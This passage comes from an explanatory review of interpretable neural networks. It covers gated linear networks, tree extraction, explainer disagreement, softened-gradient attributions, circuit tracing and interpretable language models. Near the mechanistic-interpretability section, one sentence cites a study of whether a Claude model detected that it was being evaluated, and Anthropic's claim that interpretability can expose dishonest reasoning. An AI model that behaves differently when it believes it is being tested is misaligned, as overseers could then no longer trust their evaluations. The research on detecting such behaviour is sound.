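| Disjunctive normal network | 89.8 | 74.8 | 61.6 |
| Best existing tree algorithm | 84.9 | 64.7 | 61.3 |
| Linear classifier | 63.4 | 61.9 | 60.7 |

In 20 and 100 dimensions, the extracted tree beats the ReLU network and every existing tree algorithm in the comparison. Banerjee and colleagues also report that its hyperplanes closely match those of the true tree. In 500 dimensions, the method largely fails, even with 50,000 training points. The extracted tree is less than two points better than a linear classifier, and the DLGN itself is only about four points better.

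The data suited the DLGN unusually well. The tree's boundaries were flat and passed through the origin, as the gating hyperplanes do, and the four layers of gates matched the four tests on the way to each leaf. Matching the form of the data was not enough by itself, since the disjunctive normal network can also represent such a tree exactly but scored almost 20 points lower than the DLGN in 100 dimensions. It is still untested whether the gates would be as informative if the true boundaries were curved, or if the researchers did not know them.

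The first DLGN also supplies only the tree's root. Each later test comes from a new DLGN trained on part of the data, so a full tree of depth 4 requires 15 networks. The resulting tree does not represent the first DLGN faithfully. In 100 dimensions, it makes about twice as many errors as that DLGN, and the two models must disagree on at least 6% of the test points. Anyone who used the tree to explain the DLGN's decisions would face Rudin's objection to surrogate models.

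Banerjee and colleagues do not recommend the procedure for learning trees. They compare it to a mechanic's showing that he understands a car by building other machines from its parts. Someone who wants an oblique tree can train one directly, as *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) does with gradient descent and hard branches.

### Accuracy on real tables

Banerjee and colleagues also compared the models on 20 real tabular datasets with two classes each, among them census, credit and spam data. The DLGN and random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best. The DLGN had the higher average accuracy on nine datasets, the random forest on eight, and they tied on three. The DLGN had been less accurate than the ReLU network on images, but it was more accurate on 18 of these 20 datasets, often by less than a percentage point.

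Part of that advantage may come from weak ReLU baselines. On a home-equity credit dataset, the ReLU network scored 66.2%, below both the DLGN (71.9%) and a plain linear classifier (70.7%). The researchers also tuned the steepness of the DLGN's soft gates and its number of training batches, but they list neither setting among those they tuned for the ReLU network.

A single decision tree from the standard CART algorithm averaged about three points less than the DLGN over the 20 datasets, although it scored 3.5 points higher on electricity prices. The average gap is modest evidence against Rudin's view that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones on structured data.

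One variant of the DLGN stores a separate value for every path instead of using a value network. Because this requires so many values, the researchers limited it to at most 80 hyperplanes, and its accuracy was still within about one point of the standard DLGN's on average. In principle, a person could examine 80 hyperplanes in a credit model one by one. But Banerjee and colleagues report only accuracies for the real datasets, without interpreting any hyperplanes or showing an extracted tree. Neither they nor Yadav and colleagues asked people to predict a model's decisions or find its mistakes, so it is unknown how well anyone would understand a DLGN.

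### Why the gates move: layers as lenses

The 2025 paper leaves open why gates should find a boundary that separates labels only in part of the space. Ramaswamy, who presented it at ICLR, gave the beginnings of an answer in Banerjee and colleagues' conference slides. They isolate the part of a DLGN's output that passes through one unit:

σ(β · ⟨v, x⟩) · A(x)

Here v holds the coefficients of the unit's gating hyperplane, and σ is the soft gate, with steepness β. A(x) adds up the values of all paths through the unit, each multiplied by the gates of the other layers on that path. If training adjusts v directly, the derivative of this expression with respect to v is

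β · σ′(β · ⟨v, x⟩) · A(x) · x

A training point's influence on the hyperplane is therefore proportional to A(x), which is zero when the other layers have switched off every path through the unit.

In the three-variable tree above, suppose the other gates on a unit's paths are on only where x₂ is positive and x₃ is negative. The unit then trains on a quarter of the data, where the sign of x₁ predicts the label perfectly. Once its hyperplane has moved towards x₁ = 0, the unit restricts the data that other units receive. If another unit receives only points with negative x₁, the sign of x₂ predicts their labels perfectly, compared with three-quarters of the labels in the whole dataset.

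In *Layers as Lenses*, a November 2025 talk at IISc, Ramaswamy developed this into a general account of feature learning. For any one layer, the other layers act as a lens that gives some inputs more weight than others. Each unit separates the data it receives through this lens and is also part of the lens for other layers, which creates a positive feedback loop. The abstract describes this loop as the core mechanism of feature learning in deep networks.

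The abstract for Ramaswamy's second *Layers as Lenses* talk, in June 2026, is more cautious. It describes the feedback as a hypothesis about "gated deep networks" and mentions evidence that aspects of the account "may extend to ReLU networks". For DLGNs, it makes the stronger claim that the analysis gives predictive control over the course of training from the starting weights. As of early December 2026, no public paper appears to contain the theorems or the ReLU experiments, so other researchers cannot yet check them.

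*Position* (2025), an independent work, describes a similar feedback in networks without gates. When a model multiplies two weights a and b together, the size of each sets how fast the other changes during training. Such a network cannot hide data points from a unit, so this supports the account's claim about feedback but not its claim about the lens.

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) connect gates to ReLU networks more directly. They trained a ReLU network on four points that either a flat or a bent boundary could separate, and compared it with two gated linear networks, one with gates suited to each boundary. The ReLU network's loss closely followed that of whichever gated network learned faster, so it sometimes adopted a bent boundary where a flat one would have worked. But Jarvis and colleagues chose the gates in advance and kept them fixed, so their experiment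 doesn't show how gates move.

ReLU networks provide more direct evidence of movement. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites a finding by Humayun and colleagues that, late in training, the small regions on which a ReLU network is linear move away from the data points and towards the decision boundary. This resembles what the DLGN's hyperplanes did in the tree experiment, though the imbalance on the circle appeared early in training. The movement is compatible with Ramaswamy's explanation but does not test it, since other mechanisms could also move the regions towards the boundary.

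## 2025 to 2026: Rival approaches and the problem of scale

Banerjee and colleagues objected that LIME and Grad-CAM are not guaranteed to give faithful explanations, but they tested neither method. Other researchers have produced most of the evidence against attribution methods, as well as the best attempt to repair them.

### Explainers that disagree

In *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Is Not Post-Hoc Explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) take much the same position as Lakshminarayanan and his colleagues. They want neural networks that are interpretable by design, and they reject both black boxes with post-hoc explanations and a return to decision trees. Their article is a viewpoint piece and reports no new experiments. It cites studies of more than 50 explanation methods, on data from criminal justice, healthcare and education, which found strong,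 systematic disagreement between methods.

A bank that has to explain a refused loan could therefore run several explanation methods and choose the explanation it likes best. Asking people which explanation they trust doesn't settle the choice either. In the user studies that Swamy and colleagues review, no method stood out as the most trustworthy, and people mostly preferred explanations that matched what they already believed.

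Two explanation methods can rank the inputs differently and both be right about what they measure. Gradient saliency measures the effect of a tiny change in each input, while LIME fits a model to the effects of much larger changes. But an applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan has not specified a size of change, and there is usually no known correct explanation to check the rankings against.

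InterpretCC, one of the designs Swamy and colleagues propose, switches parts of a network on and off for each input, as the DLGN does. A first layer selects groups of input features and sends each selected group to its own sub-network. The list of selected groups is the explanation. It correctly shows which features the sub-networks received, but not why the first layer chose those groups or what the sub-networks did with them. A DLGN's list of active paths covers the whole computation but is far longer.

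### Softening the gates after training

The best reply to these criticisms also starts from the path view. It keeps the trained network and changes how the explanation is computed. In *Tapping into the Black Box*, Satkiewicz (2025) argued that a trained ReLU network approximates a simpler model that is linear in path space, where the neural path kernel compares inputs. On this hypothesis, a stable pattern of strong paths forms early in training, and gradients look noisy because gates completely block signals that are even slightly below zero.

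Satkiewicz therefore softens the gates when computing the explanation, but leaves the prediction unchanged. Ordinary gradient saliency works backwards from the class score and multiplies the signal at each ReLU by 0 or 1. A 2026 version of his method, written with Roberto Corizzo and Marcin Pietroń, replaces this multiplier with Φ(q/τ). Here q is the unit's weighted sum, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ sets how gradual the rise is. The result, called a "soft pullback", has one number per pixel value.

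Suppose a score is the sum of two ReLU units with weights w₁ and w₂, whose weighted sums for some image are 1.2 and −0.3. The second unit is off, so the score is 1.2 and its gradient is w₁. With τ = 0.6, the setting in the experiments, the soft pullback is about 0.98w₁ + 0.31w₂. It includes the second unit's feature, which a slightly different image might have switched on.

The three researchers compared explanations on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. One of their tests, called infidelity, changes random patches of a picture and uses the explanation to predict how the class score will change. The infidelity score is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better. The table includes two established attribution methods, integrated gradients and DeepLift, which compare the input with a baseline. Pullback ascent moves the picture five steps in the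 direction of the soft pullback, recalculating the direction at each step, and uses the total change as the explanation.

| Explanation | ResNet50 | VGG | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 100.1 | 8.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 66.8 | 75.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepLift | 73.2 | 85.7 | 13.1 |
| Soft pullback | 6.0 | 16.3 | 6.3 |
| Pullback ascent | 5.4 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

On ResNet50, the gradient's error is about 14 times that of the soft pullback. This is evidence against the usual attribution methods, but also that a better post-hoc method can avoid some of their errors. Computing a soft pullback takes about one backward pass, requires no retraining and does not reduce the model's accuracy.

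The researchers replaced gradients with pullbacks in four procedures and compared the two on five measures in three networks, for a total of 60 comparisons. Pullbacks did better in 46 comparisons and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. Pullbacks did better in all 12 comparisons on infidelity and all 12 on whether the explanation pointed to the right part of the picture, but in only 11 of 24 on the two other measures of faithfulness, which use correlations.

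The soft pullback scores better, but it is only an approximate reading of the network's calculation. In ResNet50 and VGG, the ordinary gradient describes the linear calculation the network performs on a given input, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives the score, apart from constant terms. In the two-unit example, this gives the correct 1.2, whereas the soft pullback gives about 1.08. The soft pullback trades some accuracy on that input for a better description of nearby inputs. This can improve its infidelity score, because the test replaces whole patches of a picture, a large change that may switch many gates. The test also rescales each explanation to its best fit before scoring it, so the score depends on the explanation's direction but not its size.

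The explanation also depends on τ, a value the researchers chose that is not part of the network. In ResNet50 and VGG, raising τ towards 1 made explanations more stable but lowered both correlation scores. Another weakness is that, on ResNet50, pullback ascent's explanations for the correct class and for a random other class had an average correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.002 for the same procedure with gradients. Satkiewicz suggests that different classes share visual features. That is plausible, but the correlation recalls Rudin's complaint about nearly identical maps for a husky and a flute.

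The 2026 version moves the path argument to an appendix, which credits Lakshminarayanan and Singh with the first systematic study of the path perspective. It leaves for future work the hypothesis that strong paths become fixed early in training. The experiments support softened gradients as an explanation method but do not show that the network contains a simpler linear model.

### Tracing circuits in finished models

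Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also look for exact mechanisms, but in models that nobody designed to be readable. Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga give mechanistic interpretability as an example of post-hoc interpretability in their slides for *Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning*, a tutorial at the AI conference AAAI 2026. They do so in one line of a list of topics the tutorial leaves out, and they don't argue for it. The label fits the usual definition of post-hoc, since the analysis begins after training.

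A leading example is *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately. The researchers trained a more readable substitute for the perceptrons, with up to 30 million features for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only about a hundred features are active at any position, and many correspond to concepts a person can name.

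The substitute is an approximation. In an 18-layer research model, the version with substituted perceptrons chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easiest cases.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute model's errors and freeze the attention patterns at their original values, so that its outputs match the original model's exactly. They acknowledge that matching outputs do not guarantee the same mechanism, a point Rudin made with COMPAS. They therefore perturb features and check whether the original model responds as the traced circuit predicts. The results generally agree qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations.

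Experiments by Kat Dearstyne and Kamal Maher, reported in *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, raise a concern about this type of substitute. In their case study, the original computation takes two steps, but a substitute can reproduce the outputs perfectly in one. The training penalty for having many active features favours the shorter route, so the explanation omits the middle step. The researchers were still adding case studies to find out how general the problem is.

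Freezing attention also leaves a gap in Anthropic's circuits, which show what information moved between words but not why it moved. The 2020 path view had a similar gap because it did not explain why gates were on.

The laboratories' own assessments are mixed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now chooses tasks connected to concrete safety goals and tests its methods on them. Nanda cited an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model detected that it was being evaluated, in which the simple method of adjusting the model's internal activations worked better than more complex ones.

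Anthropic is more optimistic, and says on its research page that its techniques make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. In one project, it trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. The translation could be very useful for safety work even if it isn't exact, but readers would still need a way to check it against the computation.

### What would change in a larger DLGN

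When a DLGN makes the decisions itself, its readout needs no such check. But nobody appears to have published a test of a DLGN on language or on images beyond CIFAR-100. On the CIFAR datasets, plain DLGNs scored 6 to 12 percentage points below the large standard networks they were built to match. Nobody knows whether that gap would grow on larger images.

If every hidden layer has the same width, the number of paths to one output is the width raised to the power of the number of hidden layers, while the number of gating hyperplanes is only the width times the number of hidden layers.

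| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Gating hyperplanes | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 128 | 512 | 268 million |
| 4 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1.1 trillion |
| 8 | 128 | 1,024 | 72 quadrillion |

The computer never has to list these paths, because the value network adds them up layer by layer. But a person who wants to know the reason for one decision would have to look at the paths themselves. If half the gates are on in each of four layers of 128 units, about 17 million paths contribute to that decision. Reading only the largest ones would make the explanation an approximation again, and possibly a poor one, because the many small positive and negative values left out can add up to a large number.

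A list of hyperplanes is shorter than a list of paths, but each hyperplane becomes harder to interpret as the input grows. In a fully connected DLGN, a single gate has 3,072 coefficients for a CIFAR image and 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers. The hyperplane determines exactly which images switch the gate on, but it is a threshold on a weighted sum of pixel values, and pictures with nothing visible in common can have the same sum. A large coefficient on the green value of one pixel probably has no meaning by itself, unlike a large coefficient on missed payments in a table of loan applications.

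Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga start from a definition that Been Kim and colleagues proposed in 2016, under which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Even an exact formula can fail that standard. People presumably could not read high-dimensional half-spaces, though nobody has run the experiment. Convolutional DLGNs might be easier to read, because the gates in their early layers depend only on small patches of the picture. The weak results on 500-dimensional data suggest that the gates may also fail to find the right boundaries.

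Transformers raise a more basic problem. An attention layer gives every pair of positions a score, computed from the inputs xᵢ and xⱼ at those positions and two weight matrices:

scoreᵢⱼ = ⟨W_Q xᵢ, W_K xⱼ⟩

It then converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1, which determine how much information position i takes from each position j. The score multiplies one part of the input by another, whereas a DLGN's gate depends on a weighted sum of the input. If each position held a single number and both matrices were 1, the score would be x₁x₂. This is positive when both numbers have the same sign, so the positive region is two opposite quarters of the plane rather than a half-space.

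With the attention weights held fixed, the output is still a sum over paths, each multiplied by fractions instead of zeros and ones. Circuit tracing relies on this linearity. But the regions where a path matters are no longer intersections of half-spaces. Satkiewicz accordingly limits the clean separation between fixed weights and input-dependent gates to feedforward and convolutional networks, which are also the types that Lakshminarayanan and his colleagues have studied. A linearly gated language model would need a different way to move information between words, and how well it would perform is unknown.

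### Language models built to be read

Two recent projects have built interpretability into language models without using half-space gates, so their results are relevant to the general argument for interpretability by design but not to the DLGN.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers at OpenAI to write Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit therefore had few connections for a person to follow. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit, or part of a model, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

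One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An early layer has one unit that detects an opening quotation mark and another that detects whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The DLGN papers contain no comparable case of someone predicting a new error from reading a trained model.

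Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits they examined closely.

The design makes post-hoc analysis easier but does not replace it. To find a circuit, the researchers deleted units from a trained model by fixing each at its average value, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) depends less on isolating circuits and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, unlike the weights in ordinary models.

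Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, took a cheaper route with Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The February announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of text. The June technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes an extra layer between the transformer and its output. The score of every possible next token is exactly the sum of contributions from three sources: concepts with human-readable labels, unlabeled concepts that the model discovered, and a remainder. To supply the labels, the company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained another model to mark them in the text.

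Users can turn a concept up or down and see how the output changes. They can also measure a word's importance by replacing it with a blank. Such tests often use inputs unlike a model's training data, but Steerling-8B was trained on text with blanks to fill in.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concept layer from that of less training. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the layer, across three orders of magnitude of computation, and found that the layer lowered performance by a small amount that stayed fixed with scale. As computation increased, the models with the layer predicted concepts more accurately and passed more of each prediction through them instead of the remainder.

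These results are the best evidence so far that interpretability by design need not involve larger trade-offs as language models grow. However, the interpretability they demonstrate is much less complete than the DLGN's. The exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to words. A transformer still determines which concepts are active, much as an ordinary ReLU network set the gates in the deep gated network of 2020.
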